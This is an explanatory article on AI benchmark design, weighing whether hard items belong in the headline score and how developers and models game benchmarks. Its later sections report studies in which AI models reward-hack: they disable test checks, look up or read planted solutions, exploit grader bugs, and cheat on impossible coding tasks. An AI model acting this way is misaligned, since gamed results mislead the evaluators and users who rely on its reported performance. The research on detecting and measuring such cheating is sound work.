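# Separating required test items from optional hard cases in AI benchmarks

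## What changes when hard items are left out of a benchmark's main score?

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Each question or task, together with its marking rule, is called an item. An item may be a one-line question with four answers to choose from, or a request to repair a fault in a large piece of software, after which a program checks whether the repair works. Nobody can observe an ability such as "mathematical ability" directly, so benchmarks use items to measure it indirectly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for large language models, uses the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports a claim about the ability behind it.

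Most benchmarks have a headline score, the one number that people quote. It is often the share of items the model answered correctly, according to *New Report* (2026), a notice on the statistics of AI testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers mostly report such scores as if they were the same thing as the ability being tested. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo lists a set of tasks, a scoring rule, a public comparison and sometimes a pass mark among the things people mean by "benchmark". Taking the hard items out of the headline score leaves the tasks unchanged but changes the scoring rule, and with it the public comparison.

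Developers care about that comparison because they benefit greatly from a good headline score. Chief executives recite their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders, according to Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). When Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, it announced that the model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 59, PYMNTS reported in *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists downloads, citations and institutional trust among the winner's rewards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) names procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. Scores have also affected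 funding for the whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a poor showing on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long shortage of AI funding, and a result on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it.

### One test, two winners

Take an invented benchmark of 100 items, 80 of them standard and 20 hard, and two models that have both attempted everything.

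| | Standard items solved (of 80) | Hard items solved (of 20) | Headline with all 100 counted | Headline with hard items left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76 | 5 | 81% | 95% |
| Model B | 74 | 10 | 84% | 92.5% |

B leads by three points when all items are counted, but A leads by two and a half when the hard items are left out. The models are the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because different items are counted. Someone who sees only the right-hand column also can't tell that B solves twice as many hard items as A.

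Fewer than 20 hard items would be enough to put B ahead. Suppose the benchmark had only eight, and the models solved them at the same rates, two for A and four for B. Each model would then have 78 right out of 88. In this example, B leads if hard items make up more than one eleventh of the score, and A leads if they make up less.

Both leads are too small to support strong conclusions. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A's lead of two items out of 80 holds for the fixed set but is weak evidence that A would also lead across the wider population.

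### Running an item and counting it

"Leaving out" the hard items can mean two different things, and discussions of benchmark design often run them together. The benchmark's maker decides whether every developer must run an item and report the result, which makes the item required or optional. The maker also decides whether the result enters the headline. The two choices give four combinations:

1. Required and counted: a developer runs all 14,042 MMLU questions and publishes the share its model got right.
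2. Required but not counted: a university puts trial questions in an exam, every student sits them, and they add nothing to the grade.
3. Optional but counted: a developer skips some items and publishes a score worked out over the rest.
4. Optional and not counted: a benchmark's maker posts 20 extra-hard tasks on a separate page, and the headline stays the same whether or not a developer tries them.

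Unscored trial questions are an established practice in education. Under the rule in St. George's University's *Unscored Experimental Questions*, each written exam includes about 15 to 20 of them, and the university uses the answers to judge whether a question is reliable enough to add to its regular question bank. The trial questions are no harder than the others, so this example shows only that an examiner can collect answers without counting them toward the score.

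Items that are optional to run but still count toward the main score cause problems. If skipped items drop out of the sum, a developer does best by skipping whatever its model fails, and model B above could report 84 right out of 84. If skipped items score zero, they are in effect required. Something close to optional-but-counted items has occurred by accident. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* (2026), OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, citing "infrastructure challenges". A model that solved 70% of the 477 could score from about 67% to 71% on the full 500, depending on how it would have done on the 23 missing problems.

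A stress set is a group of especially hard items reported separately from a benchmark's main score. In the design discussed here, running the stress set is also optional. Moving items into it from the required, counted part of the benchmark makes two changes. The items no longer count toward the main score, so developers can't raise that score by doing well on them, whether honestly or by cheating. Developers also no longer have to publish their results on these items, so the results may never appear. A benchmark could make the first change without the second by requiring every developer to run the hard items and reporting the results in a separate column. Arguments that the split discourages cheating are usually about the first change, while most concerns about lost information are about the second.

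### Three meanings of "hard"

Testing has a standard measure of how hard an item is: the proportion of examinees who answer it correctly. That is the international vocabulary for certification exams, as given in the IADC Lexicon's *Item Difficulty* (confusingly, a high figure means an easy item). A more refined measure, the Rasch model, puts the ability of each test-taker, θ, and the difficulty of each item, β, on one scale, and gives the chance of a correct answer as

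$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. That chance is about 88% for a test-taker two units above the item's difficulty and about 12% for one two units below. On either measure, an item's difficulty depends on who took the test, and for AI benchmarks, that group varies.

Some benchmark items are hard for people, such as those in GPQA, a set of science questions written by specialists. Experts in the relevant field reached 65% accuracy, while skilled people from other fields reached 34%, even with full web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* explains how GPQA's makers used such results to choose the questions.

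Other items are hard for the models used to select them. The makers of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, ran eight models on the old questions and removed the 5,886 that most of the models got right, as Wolfe also recounts. A stricter version, a failure screen, keeps only the items that the chosen models get wrong. Such screens are biased. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes experiments in which the ranking of models changed depending on which model did the filtering. A model built on the same base as the filter never rose in rank as a result. Hard items can also turn up without a screen. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test made from a puzzle website's archive, 17 of 255 shared puzzles stumped all nine models tested, including GPT-6.1, which solved about three quarters of the set.

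Some items are built to mislead models but not people. The 100 brainteasers in *BrainBench* (2026) are trivially easy for people, but each targets a known weakness in models, typically a rule of thumb that nearly always works and fails in the case described. The best of eight leading models from early 2026 scored 80.3%.

These meanings overlap less than one might expect. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated how hard questions were for language models by fitting the Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They then compared these estimates with human yardsticks such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, and for most yardsticks found little or no positive correlation. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems. On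 MMLU-Pro, the correlation with answer length was −0.28, so questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models. The data came from a public leaderboard of mostly open models, which might limit the result, but NIST found much the same with 22 frontier models on the most selective part of GPQA, where the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

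A benchmark maker who sets aside the items that experts call hardest will remove many that are easy for models and keep many that models fail. Setting aside the items that models fail avoids this mismatch, but the selection then depends on which models the maker had available.

### Ways to game a score

Gaming a benchmark means raising its score without a matching improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. Different remedies work for different forms of gaming.

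Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can be deliberate, but it can also happen easily by accident, because models learn from huge collections of web text that may include published tests. Developers can search their data for exact copies, but this misses paraphrased items and other datasets derived from the benchmark, two routes to contamination that *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes. Outsiders can seldom check for contamination. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, and that only a verbal agreement barred the company from training on it. This does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers of its score had to trust that it had not.

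Developers can tune a model to a test without leaked answers. A developer who runs a benchmark repeatedly and keeps the best-scoring settings gradually fits the model to that benchmark, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls adaptive overfitting. Training on material that closely resembles the test has a similar effect. Hardt's analogy is a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a better one who did not. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such training using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

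In reward hacking, a model uses a flaw in a task or its grading during the test to get credit without doing the task as intended. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched their centre's records for such cases in 2025. Some models had switched off the checks meant to test their code, and others had looked up the solution online. They call these lookups "solution contamination", although the model gets the answer through a flaw in the test's set-up, not through training. On an internal test of hacking skill, some models were supposed to exploit a specific weakness in a server but crashed it instead, and still got credit. At least 4.8% of the records from that test contained a success achieved by cheating. On the two public benchmarks they examined, they found each kind of cheating in 0.3% of records or less, though these figures are also lower bounds.

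Selective reporting changes which scores the public sees without changing the model. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let favoured companies publish only the scores they liked. Choosing the best score can raise the published result through luck alone. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the variants' true level.

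A milder form is the choice of harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, runs its actions and grades the result. In tests by the research group Epoch AI, reported by The Decoder, changing the part of the harness that steers the model and gives it tools moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 percentage points, much more than the three-point gap between models A and B. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the launch tables that four developers published in one week of September 2026, and notes that a new model may get a fresh run with the newest harness while its rivals appear with older or third-party figures.

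The case for a separate stress set of hard items rests mostly on incentives. Incentives affect what developers tune for and what they publish, because developers choose both. But a model that exploits a flaw in a grader midway through a task presumably does so whether or not the result counts toward the main score. The split therefore directly protects the main score from reward hacking only if the tasks with flawed graders are among those set aside.

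In the 100-item example, model A trails model B by three points when every item counts. If A's developer trained it on the answers to four hard items it now misses, A would lead 85 to 84. Those answers would add nothing to a main score that leaves out the hard items. On that score, however, B trails by two, and training it on the answers to three standard items it misses would put it ahead, 77 to 76. The incentive to cheat therefore moves to the 80 standard items. Cheating can gain less there, because A misses only four standard items and B six, compared with 15 and 10 hard items. Having so few unsolved items also makes it harder to tell strong models apart.

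Two questions remain. Does leaving the hardest items out of the main score reduce gaming overall, or does it shift gaming to the items that still count? And how much information about what the strongest models can do is lost? There seems to be no published trial of this design on AI developers, so for now both answers depend on indirect evidence.

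## How have existing suites divided their items?

Makers of computer benchmarks were separating compulsory results from voluntary ones long before today's language models. A well-documented case is SPEC CPU, a test of processor speed that dates from 1989. An industry body, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), publishes it. Representatives of companies that design processors sit on SPEC's committee (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, *SPEC CPU*, 2026), so the companies taking the test also help decide which results they must report.

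### Base and peak results for processors

SPEC CPU 2026 contains 52 benchmarks, most of them adapted from real software such as the SQLite database and the chess program Stockfish. They form four suites, each with its own overall score. For a speed score, SPEC's software takes the time a fixed reference machine needed for each program and divides it by the time the tested machine needed. The suite's score is the geometric mean of these ratios:

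$$S = (r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n)^{1/n}$$

In a suite of 14 programs, the largest size, doubling the speed of any one program raises the score by about 5% (a factor of $2^{1/14}$), whether the program is short or long.

SPEC defines two results, called base and peak, for the same set of programs to account for differences in how testers choose compiler settings. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for the processor, and the tester, who usually works for the machine's maker, chooses settings that tell the compiler how to make the program fast. Settings that help one program may slow another, so a tester who finds the best settings for each program can beat a tester with an identical machine who uses the same settings throughout.

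| | Base | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | The same for all programs in one language within a suite | Chosen separately for each program |
| Recompiling a program after watching a trial run | Forbidden | Allowed, if the trial uses only SPEC's training input |
| Promising the compiler something about the code that it can't work out itself | Forbidden, except the promise that the code follows the language standard | No such ban |
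| Replacing certain mathematical routines with ready-made fast ones | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Number of copies or threads the tester requests | The same for all programs in a suite | May differ from program to program |

SPEC wants the base result to show what performance to expect for users who care about speed but would rather not spend time tuning individual programs. The peak result, which SPEC also calls "aggressive compilation", is for testers willing to do that tuning. Peak results are optional, but any published on SPEC's website must appear alongside a base result.

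SPEC also has a way to handle items that are optional but still count toward the score. A tester who has tuned only some of the programs may reuse the base results for the others when calculating the peak score, and may decide to do so after the run. Untuned programs then stay in the average without scoring zero. An AI benchmark probably could not copy this, because a model that never attempted a hard item has no base result for that item to reuse.

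SPEC's base and peak scores separate results by how much tuning the tester did, not by program difficulty, since both scores include every program in the suite. Each program has three workloads, named "test", "train" and "ref". The first two are much shorter than "ref". They must run in the same session and produce valid answers, but only "ref" contributes to the score.

SPEC also bans "benchmark specials" in both base and peak. These are methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they wouldn't reasonably help independently written software. A compiler maker can clear a method by showing that it speeds up part of an independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the medians of ten runs with the method on and ten with it off. SPEC still allows trying many compiler settings and keeping the fastest, which resembles adaptive overfitting on AI benchmarks. The base rules make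 overfitting harder without removing any program from the score, because the chosen settings have to serve every program in the same language.

SPEC CPU 2026 has two other parts that are closer to optional extras. Testers may measure energy use, which produces separate official scores. They may also try Rolling Round-Robin Rate, a new way of running a changing mixture of programs at once. Madhav and colleagues describe it as an "exhibition" method for systems research, and SPEC lists no official metric for it.

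MLPerf, a family of speed tests for AI hardware and software, makes a similar division based on what entrants may change. Entrants in the closed division run an equivalent of the same reference model, which makes their results comparable. Those in the open division may alter or replace the model to show what another approach can do. A company can enter the open division without entering the closed one, so an open result may have no closed result to compare it with.

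### Diagnostic sets for language models

GLUE, a suite of language tests released in 2018, averaged results from nine tasks into one score. It also included a diagnostic set of about 1,100 sentence pairs. Experts wrote these pairs to show which features of language, such as negation, gave a model trouble. For each pair, the model had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. Anyone submitting a model to the GLUE leaderboard also had to submit its answers to the diagnostic set. The site showed these results but left them out of the average.

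The diagnostic set was therefore required but not counted. Developers couldn't improve a model's rank by training it on those sentence pairs, and they couldn't hide a poor result on them. SuperGLUE, the harder suite that followed in 2019, kept the set because leading models still did badly on it. It again asked submitters for their models' answers and left the results out of the average. The two suites are a precedent for showing results on difficult items beside a main score. We can't tell whether this reduced gaming, because there was no parallel leaderboard on which the same items counted.

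HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, divided its tests by purpose. The overall comparison of models used 16 core scenarios, which covered common uses such as answering questions and summarising text. Another 26 targeted scenarios examined particular skills and risks, including reasoning and the repetition of copyrighted text. The researchers chose the targeted scenarios for what they tested rather than for their difficulty, though some were difficult.

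HELM's makers also ran the models themselves, so model developers could not skip any part of the test, whether or not it was labelled required. SPEC lets testers run its benchmarks, but its licence requires anyone who publishes a result to follow the rules or label the figure an estimate. Many AI benchmarks have neither central testing nor such a licence. Anyone can download the items, run some of them and publish a score, so running the "required" items is often only customary. A benchmark maker who wants only the hard items to be optional would first need to ensure that testers run the standard ones.

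### HealthBench

HealthBench is one suite that people can run in parts. OpenAI researchers developed it with 262 physicians to test how well models handle conversations about health. Physicians wrote marking criteria for each conversation, and a second AI model judges which criteria an answer meets. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a ready-to-run version of the test, gives the example of a patient who is nervous about insulin. An answer earns seven points for explaining how to monitor safety and loses eight for inventing clinical information. A conversation's score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

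The full set has 5,000 conversations and is the default. Inspect Evals also offers two smaller sets, each with its own command:

- **Consensus** has 3,671 conversations and covers 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. Its purpose is a less noisy result.
- **Hard** has 1,000 conversations, meant for finding where strong models fail.

Models may score low on an item because it demands a lot of medical judgement or because reasonable doctors would mark it differently, and difficulty alone can't distinguish the two. The Consensus set contains items chosen by agreement among physicians. This method removes some of the disputed items and can keep difficult ones whose marking is clear.

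Inspect Evals describes the Hard items only as "carefully selected difficult samples", which leaves open whether physicians or models found them difficult. If the items were selected using models' scores, the set could have the same bias as other sets selected for model failures.

The Hard conversations make up a fifth of HealthBench's full set, the same proportion as the hard items in the invented 100-item benchmark. HealthBench can therefore score the difficult cases separately while still counting them in its default score. However, the software lets developers run Consensus alone, so readers may not get both figures.

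### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests whether a model can write changes to open-source projects that the maintainers would accept. Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would reject a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

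Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, divided the first version's 150 tasks into nested sets. Extended contained all 150, Main the hardest 100, and Diamond the hardest 50. The launch post reported results on Diamond first, where the best model scored 13.4%, and then results on the two larger sets.

The choice of headline score determines how much the hardest tasks count. The hardest 50 make up all of the Diamond score, half of Main and a third of Extended. Cognition didn't publish a score for the easiest 100 tasks alone, which would have been the headline if it had left out the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues don't explain why they nested the sets or how they ranked the tasks. They do say that every available model scored poorly on Diamond, which they called "unsaturated", so they evidently valued it partly because it left room for future models to improve.

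In a Hacker News discussion that streamer45 started, swyx, a member of the FrontierCode team, wrote that one aim had been to find interesting things in the results on easy tasks too.

Nested scores let a reader work out results that the benchmark's maker hasn't listed. Write $D$, $M$ and $E$ for a model's scores on Diamond, Main and Extended. Then

$$\text{middle 50 tasks} = 2M - D, \qquad \text{easiest 50 tasks} = 3E - 2M$$

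This is exact only if all three scores come from the same runs. Cognition ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported the best level, which might differ from set to set. Even so, the three nested scores show fairly well how a model performs as tasks get harder.

Version 1.1 had only Main and Extended, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which gives no reason for dropping Diamond. The 50 hardest tasks presumably still made up half of Main, but readers could no longer separate them from the middle 50 or apply the first formula, which needs Diamond. A suite can therefore count hard items in full without showing the results on them separately. With a stress set, hard items would not count toward the main score, but readers could see the results on them if developers published them.

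Epoch AI chose the Main score for its own chart of version 1.1, although Cognition had led the original launch with Diamond. People who republish a benchmark's results may prefer a different headline score from the one its maker proposed. The same could happen to a suite that set its hardest items apart. If journalists and rival developers quoted the stress set more often than the official headline score, much of the incentive to game the stress set would return.

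In version 1.1, coding agents could use the internet, but any run flagged for unfair use, such as consulting a page that contained the solution, scored zero. The tasks themselves stayed in the benchmark.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) moved further from the nested design by presenting one score per model. Its tasks come from a wider range of projects than those in version 1.1 and have 43% more blocking criteria, and the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code. Cognition complained that most coding benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that the best models soon score too close to the ceiling to tell apart. It said the new version separated models more clearly, and the eight models it compared spread over 28 percentage points, up from 11 on version 1.1. Because the whole test was harder, Cognition no longer needed a hard subset to separate the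 models.

### Other recent suites

Several other suites have taken the same approach as FrontierCode 2.0. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 long programming tasks, updated in September 2026. A model has up to 20 hours for each task, one of which is to rebuild the version-control program git in another programming language. The headline score averages five attempts at every task, and there is no separate easier set. The site also publishes each model's best and worst attempts and its scores by subject area, while keeping every task in the main score.

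Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, moved to harder tasks with version 3.0 because models had saturated many of the old ones. Version 3.0 reported pass rates over all 74 tasks, and the best was about 34%. Its makers plan to keep releasing new versions as models improve, and by late October Cognition was citing version 4.0. Regular replacement keeps difficult items in the score, but it breaks comparisons with older results.

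MirrorCode, from Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, sorts its tasks into small, medium and large. Models have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported an overall solve rate of 56% for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, although no model had solved any of the large tasks. Including those tasks lowered every model's rate in the same proportion. If every model fails the same fifth of a benchmark's items, each model's overall score is four fifths of its score on the rest, and the ranking is unchanged. That holds only until a model solves one of those items, honestly or by cheating.

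The expense of running hard items is also a reason to make them optional, and it is unrelated to gaming. A single run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. A university group might reasonably want permission to skip such a task, but a company with a weak result could cite the same expense to justify leaving it out.

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, comes closer to separating required items from optional hard ones. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing blog, lists 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest group, and reports a separate score for Tier 4. Tier 4 has about 13% of the problems, so it would carry little weight in a pooled score. Scoring it separately can make the hardest problems more prominent, and the post includes a Tier 4 result among its opening figures.

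The table sorts these designs by whether every entry runs a given set of items and whether that set counts toward the main score. Items that a benchmark's makers run themselves go in the first row.

| | Counts in the main score | Does not count in it |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry runs it | SPEC base; HealthBench's full set, including Hard; FrontierCode; FrontierSWE; Terminal-Bench 3.0; MirrorCode | SPEC's two short workloads; the GLUE and SuperGLUE diagnostic set; HELM's targeted scenarios |
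| Entrants may skip it | Tuning of individual programs within SPEC's peak score | SPEC's peak and energy results, taken beside base; MLPerf's open division |

No hard set falls clearly into the bottom right-hand cell, where developers may skip the items and the headline score excludes them. FrontierMath's Tier 4 might, if developers are free to leave it out. Most of the 2026 suites include their hard items in the headline score, and FrontierCode's launch post listed the score for its hardest 50 tasks first. These are only a handful of suites, mostly for coding, so they can't show how common each design is across AI testing. They suggest that makers who want to compare the strongest models see difficult items as the useful part of the test.

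These suites also differ in tuning, as SPEC's base and peak results do, though they don't publish the two kinds of result side by side. FrontierSWE runs every model in the same minimal harness at its maximum reasoning effort, which resembles base. FrontierCode 1.1 ran models through several harnesses, including some that developers built for their own models, and reported each model's best effort level, which is closer to peak. One model's small lead over another on FrontierCode might therefore come partly from the harness, even though both attempted the same tasks.

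To limit contamination, benchmark makers tend to divide items by who can see them. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a test of software repair, has a public set, a held-out set and a private set built on code from start-up companies. For the public and held-out sets, Scale Labs chose projects whose licences might discourage developers from training on the code. Cognition keeps all of FrontierCode's tasks private for the same reason, and MirrorCode holds back three of its 25 programs. Restricting access protects easy and hard items alike. Dividing by difficulty would add to that protection only if cheating were more common, or more beneficial, on the hard items.

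## Is gaming concentrated in the hardest items?

Setting hard items aside protects the main score only from the cheating that happens on those items. Suppose they make up a share $h$ of a benchmark and a model cheats on them $k$ times as often as on the standard items. The share of its cheating that falls on the hard items is

$$\frac{hk}{hk + (1-h)}$$

In the invented benchmark of 80 standard and 20 hard items, $h$ is 0.2. If the model cheats equally often on all items, leaving out the hard ones removes a fifth of the cheating, the same as leaving out 20 items at random. It would remove half only if the cheating rate were four times as high on hard items as on standard ones. However, the formula counts every act of cheating equally, even though some gain more points than others.

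Most of the direct evidence concerns reward hacking. Researchers can plant a shortcut in a task and see whether a model takes it, but they can't observe how a developer chooses training data.

### Harder tasks with the same shortcuts

A clean way to test the effect of difficulty is to make a task harder to solve honestly while keeping the shortcut the same. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text versions of three puzzles. With each puzzle, they gave the model a small mock file system containing two planted shortcuts: a copy of the solution and a bug in the game's code. Software recorded any use of either shortcut, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether the model had cheated.

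Each puzzle had five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the number of allowed guesses fell from six to two. Tower of Hanoi went from three disks to seven, which lengthens the shortest solution from 7 moves to 127. The sliding 15-puzzle started after 5 to 50 random shuffles. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played ten games at every level of every puzzle. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate (the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut) rose steadily with difficulty.

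That comes to 750 games but only ten for each combination of model, puzzle and level. A hack rate of 50% measured on ten games has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the consistent direction across many combinations is better evidence than the size of any single step. Roth and colleagues also concede that a model may open a solution file out of curiosity, and their software still counts this as a hack.

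*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made a similar comparison using longer computer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard version could have up to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the available shortcuts were the same. Solving a task without shortcuts typically took 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one.

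All 13 models hacked more on the hard versions. The last two columns below apply Thaman's rates to the invented 100-item benchmark.

| Model | Hack rate, standard | Hack rate, hard | Hacks expected on 100 items | Share of hacks on the 20 hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.4 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.3 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.5 | 53% |
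| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 4.8 | 34% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 13.4 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 15.6 | 29% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% | 5.5 | 33% |

On average, the hack rate doubled on the hard versions. Leaving out the hard fifth of the benchmark would remove a third of the hacks and modestly lower the hack rate among the counted items, from 5.5% to 4.6%. The share removed is largest for the models that hack least. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked only on hard versions, so all of its hacks would be removed, but they amount to less than half a hack per 100 items. For o3, more than two thirds of the hacks would remain.

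These figures are less exact than they look. Thaman ran 40 task instances per model, or about 240 separately scored steps. One hack in 240 is 0.4% and two are 0.8%, so the 0.6% rate listed for two models doesn't match a whole number of hacks. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also isn't statistically significant on its own. The agreement among all 13 models is stronger evidence, although these models date from 2024 and 2025.

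Another of Thaman's results suggests that hacking depends on more than the amount of work. In chained tasks, hacking stayed low at one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, and rose sharply at five. The fifth step is the first one graded on data that the model can't see. Thaman's explanation is that models become more likely to take shortcuts once they can't check their own answers. If so, a model could be more likely to hack a short task with a hidden test than a long task whose results it can check.

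### Hard tasks and impossible tasks

Models don't always cheat much on hard problems. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three coding agents on 154 problems that LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, labels hard, and gave them easy ways to cheat, such as access to the test files. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each cheated 0.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1%. The agents submitted honest but wrong solutions far more often, on 21% to 37% of these problems.

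Claude Code's rate of gaming is higher under a broader definition. On another 20.7% of the sound problems, it wrote a program that relied on a rough rule, such as always printing zero for large inputs. Such a program can pass many of the tests without solving the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues class this as misbehaviour but not as outright reward hacking.

The remaining nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem's own instructions. On these, Codex hacked four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the agents hacked at a far higher rate on them than on the sound ones. All 154 problems were labelled "hard", so the agents seem to have responded much more to tests that honest work could not reliably pass than to difficulty. Removing hard items from a benchmark might therefore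 reduce cheating mainly by removing faulty ones.

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini) is an extreme case because its coding tasks have contradictory tests, so a model can pass only by cheating. The right response is to report that the task can't be done. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3.6-27B on two such tasks. The model cheated in 97% of runs on one and 41% on the other, even though both were impossible.

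These rates don't carry over to ordinary hard items. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer approaches zero as an item's difficulty β rises without limit, and an impossible item lies at that limit. A model that doesn't cheat scores zero on it whatever its ability, so every point comes from cheating. On a hard but solvable item, a model can sometimes score without cheating.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also tested the same model on a solvable contest problem. They gave it a function that returned the answer but told it to solve the problem itself. In the 39 runs they compared, it solved the problem honestly 15 times, failed honestly 19 times and cheated 5 times. This is only one problem, but a forecast of the cheating rate based on the 97% figure would have been far too high.

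They mainly studied what happens inside a model before it cheats. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating in them, and recorded the difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story. This measure, which they call "task badness", rose as failed attempts accumulated. In Qwen's cheating runs on ImpossibleBench, it rose over the ten turns before the cheat from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of the internal signal. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

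Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then changed this signal directly. On the task with a 97% cheating rate, a moderate reduction in the signal lowered the rate to 39%. The model still identified the contradiction between the tests, but kept trying honest fixes for longer. A larger reduction stopped the cheating, but the model began to misread failed tests as passes. On the other task, increasing the signal raised cheating from 41% to as much as 87%. For Qwen, at least, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between difficulty and cheating. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the measure did not distinguish cheating runs from honest failures.

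If repeated failure provokes cheating, an item's difficulty for the particular model matters more than its label. A weak model also fails many standard items, and may cheat on them for the same reason a strong model cheats on hard ones. A fixed stress set chosen with the strongest models in mind would therefore leave most of the items a weak model is likely to cheat on in the main score. Failure doesn't always lead to cheating, though. In 73% of Qwen's runs without cheating, task badness at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

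An experiment in *BAITBENCH* is less consistent with the idea that hopeless tasks produce the most cheating. Seven agents had to build predictive models from tables of data in three kinds of task, each with a different planted shortcut. In one kind, the answers were random coin flips, so no honest method could reliably beat 50% accuracy. This kind had the lowest hack rate, 16.3%, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% for the two kinds that contained a genuine pattern.

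Part of that gap may come from the marking. The two AI judges disagreed most about the coin-flip task, with hack rates of 11.7% and 21.0%. They were also told not to count looking at the test answers as reward hacking if the final submission did not depend on them. But the judges' disagreement is too small to explain the whole gap, so the lack of an honest solution doesn't seem to be enough to make agents cheat.

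### The shortcuts that each benchmark leaves open

In the same experiment, the hack rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. More data makes a genuine pattern easier to learn, so this fits the finding that models cheat less when honest work is easier. But the rate didn't fall in the task where agents could look up other records from the same person or device. The rate also varied more by kind of task than by amount of data. It differed by 66 percentage points between the kinds of task with the highest and lowest rates, and by 23 between the smallest and largest datasets.

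Roth and colleagues separately tested how the shortcut affects hacking by varying how hard it was to find in Wordle. They ran each model 30 times at each of six levels. Hacking fell steadily as the shortcut became harder to find. Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, used it in every run when the instructions stated where the solution was, and never at any other level.

So cheating seems to depend on how much effort it takes compared with honest work. An easy item with an obvious shortcut may lead to more cheating than a hard item without one. The kind of shortcut also matters. In Roth and colleagues' main comparison of 12 models, GPT-5.4 never read a planted solution in the single-player games but exploited planted bugs in 28% of runs. Grok 4.1 Fast read solutions in 56.3% of runs and exploited bugs in 32%.

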